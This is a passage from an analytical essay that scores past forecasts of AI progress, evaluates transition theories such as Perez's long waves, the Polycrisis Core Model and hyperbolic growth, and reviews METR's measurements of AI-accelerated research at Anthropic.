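| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
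| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem that hard by the end of 2027.

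The misses may turn out to be somewhat less one-sided than they look, because he published in October, when a year-end forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may yet prove too high. The misses are also not independent. In early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many, including Todd, assumed a rate between the old and new ones, so most rows of the table reflect the same mistake. But the gap between a forecast of 32% and a score of 94% is far too large for either point to explain.

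Cautious forecasts were more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none.

Other scorings also found that forecasters had underestimated AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which subject specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's near-term questions, including whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The specialists' probability was almost four times as high, which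 counts in their favour, but both groups had thought it unlikely.

Simple extrapolation did much better on at least one question. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete, now thinks it is close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the prediction has not fully come true, but there is a year left for it to do so.

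### Is trend extrapolation one big idea?

In Tetlock's first study, statistical models beat the foxes, even though such models are narrower than any hedgehog's theory. Relying on few ideas therefore can't be what makes hedgehogs inaccurate. The models had the advantage of using past data consistently, and they predicted change only when the data supported it. A hedgehog's theory gives its holder a reason to expect change even without that support.

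Trend extrapolation works like one of these models if the forecaster uses a measured quantity and will drop the trend when new data depart from it. It becomes one big idea if the forecaster believes the trend must continue or applies it to things nobody has measured. Kurzweil did this in 2001, when he extended accelerating progress from computing to medicine and predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year. Marchetti did it too when he insisted that the energy system would absorb every shock and return to its curve.

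Even careful forecasters who extrapolate trends have to choose which years of data to use and on what scale to extend them. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he gave too little weight to the newest data and added percentage points where he should have multiplied the scores. On a test where scores rise exponentially at first, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Knowing the subject helps with these choices, which may be why AI experts did better than superforecasters here.

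The studies support starting from the base rate or the measured trend, giving probabilities, and changing methods after a miss. They also suggest trusting specialists when the causes are regular and the specialists know how to check them. Superforecasters probably underestimated AI because they expected progress to return to a slower rate. That expectation departed from the recent trend, as predictions of upheaval by forecasters with one big theory often do.

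Following the trend fails at turning points, however, and proponents of transition theories claim to predict turning points. In 2010 the trend in American unrest suggested a quiet decade, but Turchin correctly forecast a turbulent one. Of the forecasters in these studies, the proliferation experts came closest to predicting turning points many years ahead, and they judged one country at a time to do it.

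## Claims that AI will trigger systemic tipping points

Supporters of several transition frameworks now apply them to AI. Some long-wave writers place AI in their sequence of technological revolutions and warn of a financial crash. Writers who draw on resilience theory see it as part of a wider breakdown of industrial society. Growth theorists ask whether it could restart hyperbolic growth. Some of the most specific forecasts come from people who use no such framework.

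### Which revolution AI belongs to

Perez, whose predicted golden age has not yet arrived, argued in March 2024 that AI is not a new technological revolution. She defines a revolution as a cluster of closely linked innovations, usually with a cheap new input and new infrastructure, that can lift the whole economy for decades. AI depends on the internet, which depends on cheap microprocessors, so she treats AI as a possible third leap in the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. She compares it to plastics such as nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber, which spread into almost every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of oil and mass production.

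Her other comparisons make the claim harder to test. Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the age of steam and railways, and became the core of the next revolution, but an observer in 1865 could not have known that it would. In her scheme, a technology can blend into the current revolution or prepare the next one, and she writes that AI will do the first and may also do the second.

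Others count the waves differently. *AI and the Economy* (2026) presents AI as the latest of six waves of innovation because it is "transforming cognition itself". Andrew Curry, who co-wrote the British transport scenarios of 2006, considers the opposite idea, that AI is the last stage of the digital surge, in an issue of his newsletter Just Two Things, *10 July 2025. AI* (2025). In *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025) found that AI patenting accelerated between 2000 and 2016, spread from computing firms to service industries, and drew in young and small applicants, as in the early years of past revolutions. They conclude that AI may bring a new paradigm or "at least" a radical change within the computing one, so their evidence fits both views. Their data also end six years before ChatGPT was released.

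The dispute matters because Perez's theory recommends different policies at different stages. Early in a revolution, the state should let investors experiment, and later it should regulate finance and steer the technology towards social goals. Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?*, agrees with Perez and suspects that technology leaders prefer to announce a new age because it helps them argue for deregulation. He may be right about their motives, but Perez has long wanted a more active state, and her dating also supports the policy she prefers.

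### The crash before the golden age

Perez's most checkable claim about AI is that a crash will come before a golden age. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column by John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash". She added that if an AI bubble burst, it could cause much greater instability, because the world's debts exceed three times its yearly output.

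A crash would not show whether AI belongs to the computing revolution or has started a new one, because people who hold either view should expect speculation and a crash. The years after the crash would be better evidence. Perez's theory allows broad prosperity soon after the crash if AI belongs to the computing revolution and governments act, but it predicts decades of turbulence before that prosperity if AI has started a new revolution.

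A crash would also be weak evidence for Perez's theory itself. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that Gildea found about 200 technology booms over three centuries that required a physical build-out, and that three in four ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Suppose 75% of such booms end in a bust whether or not the theory is true. Even if the theory makes a bust certain, the likelihood ratio when one happens is only 1.33, which raises a 10% belief in the theory to about 13%. A boom that ended without a bust would be stronger evidence against the theory than a bust would be for it. If the theory gives a bust a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, which would cut the same 10% belief to about 2%. However, Perez gives no date, so a supporter could always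 say that the crash was still to come.

Warren and Gildea also distinguish AI from past busts, in which investors built ahead of paying customers. AI infrastructure now earns 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to build over the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. Observers can track that growth without relying on any theory of waves.

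Other writers expect a crash soon. Labia's column *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026), which draws on Kondratiev, cites record borrowing, circular earnings and rising interest rates as signs of a late-stage mania. In early November, The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) still warned that a longer boom would do more damage when it ended.

Perez has also widened the range of events that would fit her account. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), an October 2025 interview, she names three developments that she thinks could force governments to change course: chaos caused by populist leaders, a financial crisis, and climate catastrophes. At least one of these is likely in any decade. Her website also quotes a 2026 article by Lü Peng, who reads her theory as allowing a crash to be an endpoint if the technology never becomes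 good enough. On that reading, a crash with no golden age would also fit her account.

### How the Polycrisis Core Model works

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre founded by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, uses "polycrisis" to mean crises in several systems that make one another worse. Its *Polycrisis Core Model* represents the world as eleven linked systems, including the economy, the environment, energy, food, health and violence. Homer-Dixon does not single out AI as the trigger of a collapse, but "High-tech Autocracy" is one of the stable outcomes he highlights.

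The model uses cross-impact balance analysis, a method for combining many separate judgments into consistent pictures of the future:

1. The researchers list several states that each system could be in.
2. They judge how strongly each state would encourage or discourage every state of the other ten systems, and give each effect a score.
3. A scenario picks one state for each system. The model adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the rest of the scenario.
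4. If every system is already in its best-supported state, the scenario is stable, and the researchers call it an attractor. If not, the model moves systems to better-supported states and repeats the sum until nothing changes.

Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*, a set of slides from August 2026, reports 1,832 causal judgments and 4.05 million scenarios. Both totals fit a model in which five systems have five states each, two have four states, and four have three states. Such a model has 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000 combinations of states, and scoring each of its 45 states against every state of the other systems takes 1,832 judgments. The 4.05 million scenarios are therefore a count of possible combinations, and they add no evidence beyond the 1,832 judgments.

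A toy model with two systems shows how a single contested judgment can remove a possible future. Suppose that growth encourages democracy and stagnation encourages autocracy, while democracy encourages growth and autocracy encourages stagnation. The model then has two attractors, a prosperous democracy and a stagnant autocracy. If the researchers instead judge that autocracy encourages growth, a stagnant autocracy starts to grow, growth encourages democracy, and only the prosperous democracy remains stable. Economists disagree about whether autocracy harms growth.

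### Three attractors, then ten

A year earlier, *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) reported only three highly stable outcomes for 2040. The largest, "Illiberal Decline", drew in more than three million of the four million scenarios. "Mad Max" was a general collapse, and the small "Hope attractor" combined strong democracy with relative equality and falling environmental damage.

The 2026 slides report ten attractors and give no reason for the change. The number of scenarios was already just over four million in 2025, so the set of systems and states probably stayed much the same. That leaves two likely explanations. The team may have revised some scores, or it may have counted only the most stable outcomes in 2025 and all the stable ones in 2026. A change in counting alone would have left the existing attractors in place, though it could have split the largest group. These are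 the 2026 groups, with the share of all scenarios that end in each:

| Attractor | Scenarios that end there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | About 1.8 million | 44% |
| Collapse | 677,000 | 17% |
| Hope | About 67,000 | 2% |
| The other seven, including High-tech Autocracy | About 1.5 million | 37% |

These shares are not probabilities, because the model counts every combination of states once, however unlikely it is, while the real world starts from one combination. Splitting a bad state into two would also create more scenarios that contain something bad. The shares therefore can't support Homer-Dixon's conclusion that most of humanity's likely futures are bad. The relevant result for a forecast is that "World Now", the team's description of the present, moves to Deterioration if nobody intervenes.

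His team also taught the AI system Claude the model's structure and asked it to build its own matrix. After eight hours, 40% of its scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. How much this shows depends on how often the two would have agreed by chance. If two people scored at random, each giving half the cells a 0, a quarter +1 and a quarter −1, they would match exactly 37.5% of the time and come within one point 87.5% of the time. The real scores are probably more spread out, which would make chance agreement rarer. A measure that corrects for chance would show how far the actual agreement exceeds it, if at all.

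The attractors are a better comparison. Claude's matrix produced six and the team's produced ten, although most of the scores were close, so the number of attractors is sensitive to small differences in the scores. Five of Claude's six were bad, and the other was nearly identical to the Hope attractor, which is some evidence that the good outcome does not depend on the team's exact scores. But Claude learned from much of the same published research that the team would have used, so a mistake common in that research would appear in both matrices.

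The most useful test would be a retrodiction, in which researchers describe the world of 1990 in the same eleven categories, have people score the matrix using only sources from before that year, and check whether the world of 2010 was close to the attractor the model predicted. If the model did no better than assuming no change, its forecast for 2040 would deserve little weight.

### Collapse or renewal

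Nafeez Ahmed, a British writer on global crises, uses Holling's adaptive cycle more boldly. In *"Planetary phase shift" as a new systems framework*, Ahmed (2024) combines the cycle with the theory of phase transitions, such as water freezing, and argues that humanity has reached an unprecedented turning point. *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, on his website Age of Transformation, places global industrial civilisation in the cycle's back loop, where the old order breaks down and reorganises. According to an article on the site, he considers AI the fifth great disruption of information since people first settled, and thinks it could help bring about a new system or push the world into collapse.

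A passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization* applies the same division to civilisation as a whole, with the final stage leading either to collapse or to a new cycle. Only the continuation of the present order would count against this, and because Ahmed describes a transition already under way, each year without a collapse or a new system can count as part of it. The comparison with physics weakens the claim further. Physicists can measure a magnet's temperature, which drives the change, and its magnetisation, which shows that the change has happened. Unless someone names two such quantities for industrial civilisation, "phase shift" means no more than "large change".

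RethinkX, a think tank that Tony Seba and James Arbib founded and where Ahmed has worked, gives dates and numbers. Its 2020 book *Rethinking Humanity* argues that new technologies will transform information, energy, food, transport and materials at the same time, and that society must reorganise or collapse. Seba and his colleagues had already made forecasts about two of those sectors:

| Forecast | Made | Position by 2026 |
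|---|---|---|
| All new vehicles worldwide will be electric by 2025 | 2017 | About a quarter of new cars were, including plug-in hybrids |
| Oil demand will peak at 100 million barrels a day by 2020 and fall to 70 million by 2030 | 2017 | About 103 million barrels a day in 2024 |
| Fleets of driverless electric cars will provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030 | 2017 | Open, but well under 1% |
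| The number of American cattle will halve by 2030 | 2019 | Open, with a fall of about 9% |

For both forecasts whose dates have passed, predicting no change would have been more accurate. Electric cars made up about 1% of sales in 2017, so assuming the share stayed there would have given an error of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 75 for Seba's forecast. Cattle numbers fell, which partly fits the forecast, but drought caused much of the decline, and beef prices rose to record levels when they were forecast to collapse as demand moved to cheaper proteins. RethinkX can point out that its ten-year period for driverless cars starts when regulators approve them, which it expected around 2021. Seba's forecasts of falling solar and battery prices have been much more accurate. They extended a measured trend, whereas the forecasts in the table assumed that a whole industry would tip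 as soon as the new product became cheaper.

Turchin expects AI to worsen elite overproduction by taking work from lawyers and other graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates would be the natural measure of this effect. More unrest in the United States would not show that AI had contributed, because his theory already predicted unrest there this decade. Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds would be a better test.

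### Restarting hyperbolic growth

Von Foerster's population curve has an economic counterpart. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, those ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people, so the growth rate rose with the size of the economy. This loop broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children. Machines could still raise output, but they could not do research. If AI can do research, the loop could restart, because a larger economy could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

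In 2020, the economist David Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. In his median projection, output became infinite in 2047. He treated the infinite value as a sign that the model was missing something. The date rests on the same kind of extrapolation that failed for population. In the simplest hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, the growth rate in year t is 1/(2047 − t), which is 4.8% for 2026 and 14% for 2040. Actual world output is growing by about 3% a year.

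The argument for an AI tipping point doesn't need Roodman's curve. It depends mostly on how much research effort each improvement takes. Suppose AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips and become more productive as software improves. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of effort takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Limits on chips or energy would stop the doublings long before software efficiency became infinite, but whether r is above 1 determines whether there is a burst of rapid progress.

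Sceptics reasonably reply that an economy can only grow as fast as its slowest essential part. Clinical trials take years, power stations take time to build, and people may want humans to do some jobs. Software research could therefore speed up while everything else grows at an ordinary rate for a long time. Supporters answer that enough capable AI and robots would eventually take over these tasks too, which is plausible but leaves the timing open.

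So far, the economic data are consistent with both sides' claims. According to Econofact, spending on data centres, chip factories and AI software accounted for a significant share of recent American growth. Any building boom would add to growth in the same way, so this does not show that AI is producing ideas faster. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gave a clearer threshold, defining explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year. Even a rise of about three percentage points above the present rate, sustained for several years, would be a large departure from the past half-century.

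### Forecasts that use no framework

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. All its contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

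This is the easiest of the AI forecasts to score. If AI has not reached that level by the end of 2027, forecasts of 35% and 65% will have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.42, and if it has, the scores will be reversed. The odds in favour of someone who said 50%, relative to a sceptic who said 5%, should rise tenfold if the event happens and fall by about half if it doesn't. One miss would not refute the group's view, but repeated misses would. The group's dates have moved both earlier and later since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, which is better than moving only later, but each old date should still be scored separately. "Virtually all tasks" also needs to be defined before the deadline, since two judges could disagree over a few exceptions.

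A society could have AI that beats experts at tasks without passing a tipping point. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could lose control without any sudden event. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. Companies that rely on people will lose to companies that don't, and the winners will use their wealth to influence laws, making the change harder to reverse.

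States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their rulers depend less on taxpayers. Several political scientists have found that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power, though others who compared countries with their own past dispute this. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, but it already had strong institutions. The comparison suggests that the mechanism is real but its effect is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues give no date, but propose measuring human influence, for example through the share of the economy that goes to AI instead of people. A falling human share would confirm their argument only if institutions also became less responsive to voters and workers over the same period.

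### Whether the tipping points are real, measurable and steerable

The claims differ widely in how much an observer could check:

| Claim | Observable | Date | Threshold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez: a crash precedes the golden age | Share prices, then incomes | None | None | Broad prosperity without a crash |
| Homer-Dixon: the world moves towards Deterioration | States of eleven systems | 2040 or mid-century | Limits between states | A world in 2040 that has moved elsewhere without major intervention |
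| Ahmed: civilisation is in its back loop | Collapse or a new system | Under way | Not measured | The present order carrying on |
| RethinkX: driverless fleets replace private cars | Share of passenger miles | Ten years after approval | 95% | Private cars still dominant ten years after approval |
| AI restarts hyperbolic growth | World output | 2040s in Roodman's fit | 30% a year in Davidson's definition | Ordinary growth long after AI does most research |
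| AI Futures Project: AI beats experts at virtually all tasks | Performance on tasks | Before 2028, at 35–65% | "Virtually all" | No such AI by the end of 2027, though only weakly |
| Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence | Human share of income, response of institutions | None | None | Institutions that still serve people after AI does most work |

Krueger and colleagues intend their review to help readers check claims like these by asking whether the tipping point exists, whether anyone can measure it, and who, if anyone, can steer it. On the first question, they note that definitions differ. A strict one requires a feedback, a threshold and persistence, while a looser one allows gradual change. AI research is the strongest candidate under the strict definition. AI that improves AI is a feedback, r = 1 is a threshold, and the resulting abilities would be hard to remove from the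 world. A stock market crash has a feedback, since falling prices make investors sell, but prices often recover, so it may not persist. Gradual disempowerment has a feedback and would persist, but it needs no threshold.

Thresholds are harder to measure than to describe. Krueger and colleagues use the example of "white flight", in which white residents left American neighbourhoods once the share of black residents passed some level. Early researchers found no universal tipping point. Later ones found that the threshold differed between cities and changed with attitudes and housing options. They could estimate these thresholds only because they had many neighbourhoods to compare. There is only one world economy, so nobody can estimate a global AI threshold this way. Researchers could compare industries or countries instead, although a threshold for one industry may not apply to others.

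Even good data on average attitudes can be misleading. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model, each of 100 people joins a crowd once a certain number of others have joined. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person joins, the next follows, and eventually everyone does. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the crowd stops at one person, although the average threshold has hardly changed. Companies deciding whether to replace staff with AI may behave the same way if each waits for some number of competitors to do it first. A survey of how many companies are "ready" would then be of little use in predicting whether adoption will be sudden, and researchers would have to ask each company how many competitors it is waiting for.

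Krueger and colleagues describe a related result from materials science. If the fibres in a bundle are all equally strong, the failure of a few can break the whole bundle without warning, but if their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually. Similarly, change would be more likely to be gradual if jobs differ greatly in how hard they are to automate. Economists could test this prediction with data on occupations.

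Supporters of several of these frameworks believe that people can steer the change. Homer-Dixon treats the 67,000 scenarios that lead to the Hope attractor as possible policy targets for 2040, and Perez thinks that politics will decide whether a golden age comes. This makes their work more useful to governments. It also makes it harder to refute, because they can blame a failed forecast on the wrong policies unless they state beforehand which policies would be enough. Steering also raises the question of who benefits. Krueger and colleagues warn that a transition that helps one group may harm another, and that the people who imagine the future gain power over it. Data centre owners, the workers whom AI replaces and the governments that tax both could disagree about whether the same AI transition was a success or a disaster.

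## What the record implies for the claims about AI

People who say that AI will push society past a tipping point usually make three claims. The pace claim is that AI will keep advancing fast. The impact claim is that these advances will change society greatly. The tipping claim is that the change will come at a threshold and at a time that someone can estimate, reinforce itself, and be hard to reverse.

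The pace claim could be true without the impact claim, if AI kept improving at tasks with checkable answers while most jobs changed slowly. The impact claim could also be true without the tipping claim. Electricity changed rich societies enormously, but over several decades and with no obvious threshold. Suppose a reader gives the pace claim a 90% chance, the impact claim 70% if AI keeps advancing, and the tipping claim 30% if both of the others are true. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 19%. Someone can therefore be nearly certain that AI will keep improving and still think a tipping point is unlikely.

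### How far a weak record should move anyone

Transition theorists made few forecasts of what AI would be able to do, so their failures are hardly evidence against the pace claim. Their growth curves show only that a measured trend can break when its cause changes, as population growth did when families got smaller. Their record matters a little more for the impact claim, because Tetlock's hedgehogs expected too much change. It matters most for the tipping claim, because cycle theorists tried to predict when an old order would end and mostly failed.

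Suppose a reader gives a transition theory a 20% chance of being true, and the theory correctly predicts a crisis that had a 64% chance of happening anyway. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the odds that the theory is true rise from 1 to 4 to 1.6 to 4, a probability of about 29%.

Getting from the theory to AI takes another step. Suppose the reader thinks an AI tipping point by 2040 has a 60% chance if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The reader's estimates then change like this:

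| What the reader learns | Chance that the theory is true | Chance of an AI tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 28% |
| The forecast came true | 29% | 31% |
| A forecast made with 80% confidence failed | 12% | 25% |
| The theory is worthless | 0% | 20% |

Even if the theory were completely refuted, the reader would only return to the 20% probability that someone who had never heard of it would give a tipping point. A bad record removes a reason to expect a tipping point, but that is not grounds for ruling one out.

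Agreement among theorists would be stronger evidence if they had reached their conclusions independently. Three independent warnings, each 1.6 times as likely if a tipping point is coming as if one is not, would raise the probability of a tipping point from 20% to 51%. But most of the writers who now apply their frameworks to AI are reacting to the same products and the same investment boom, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single warning.

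### Measurements of pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people and tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the original trend as a doubling every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length has reached roughly a working week and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

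METR's staff also spent eleven weeks studying unpublished data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

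The estimate surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A small experiment avoids some of the difficulties of benchmark indices. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help researchers more, but much research, unlike this task, has no single number to improve.

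AI does worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. The trends implied that models could complete tasks 33 times as long as those the same models could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean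 that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmarks.

Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could finish. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible as written, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, the pace claim is well supported for checkable tasks and only partly supported for work that depends on judgment.

### Measurements of impact

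Customers are adopting AI quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He thought it too early to call this an acceleration, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would rise as Anthropic's share of revenue did.

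A changing mix of companies can look like acceleration. Suppose one company earns 9 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243, so the yearly growth factor rises from 3.7 to 4.9 to 6.9 although neither company has sped up. Anthropic's growth has slowed. According to its securities filing of 2 November 2026, third-quarter revenue was about 47% above the second quarter's, a pace of 4.7-fold a year.

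Revenue shows that customers value AI, but not how much it changes their work. People can finish a task far faster and still gain little. If an engineer builds a tool in one hour instead of ten, but the tool is worth only an hour of work, the engineer has gained nothing. In May, METR (2026) warned that surveys of speed probably overstate AI's value for this reason. In July, METR (2026) raised the same problem about how much code Anthropic's researchers produce, because some of it may be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

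Controlled trials can err in the other direction, underestimating AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In a February update on its productivity research, METR (2026) quoted a developer who, when choosing tasks for a trial, avoided those that would be too painful without AI.

The measured effects on employment are small and uneven. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. They could rule out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. However, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues (2025) found in American payroll data that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Both studies ended before the 2026 models were released.

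Todd found no large effect on total employment or GDP by October 2026, and driverless cars still provide well under 1% of American passenger miles. But the absence of a large effect so far is weak evidence against the impact claim, because sceptics and believers could both have expected it. At the end of 2025, workers were using AI for about 5.7% of their tasks. If AI saved a third of the time on each, it would save 1.9% of working time in total, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

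### Has anyone measured a threshold or a feedback?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold of twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

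This threshold is a trigger for safety measures. The company could have chosen 1.5 or 3, and nobody expects research to behave differently at exactly 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

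A tipping point needs a feedback strong enough to sustain itself. In AI research, whether the feedback is that strong depends on whether r, the return on research effort described in the previous section, is above 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of exceeding 1, so their estimate only slightly favors a self-sustaining feedback.

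METR's public findings measure the current speed-up, which doesn't show whether research will keep accelerating. AI could double the pace of research once and then leave it there. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

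Cotra used METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. If overall progress has doubled but the growth of training compute has not, better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive to produce that gain. She then raised her estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate but probably inflated if they were describing speed rather than value.

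Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

For progress to become 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to become 5.3 times as productive if it were the only cause, but only 2.5 times as productive if computing power grew by the same factor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the compute used for experiments is separate. A supporter of the feedback claim could answer that AI's success pays for the extra chips, so they belong to the loop. That loop is slower, however, because building the chips takes time.

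Repeating METR's measurement in a year would help to settle whether AI has produced a one-off gain or one that compounds. If the gain is one-off, the same method should still give a speed-up of about 1.9 in late 2027. If the next year multiplies the speed-up by 1.9 again, it should give about 3.6. The present interval runs up to 2.8, so a second estimate of similar precision might only just distinguish the two.

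Measurements of whole societies are at an earlier stage. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to harm from AI, how well it could respond to a shock and how well it is adapting. When the researchers tried the framework on Australia, they found it difficult to judge whether the country's resilience was adequate, because nobody had defined an adequate level. Without that definition, nobody can say how far a country is from a threshold either.

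### Reasons to discount the record

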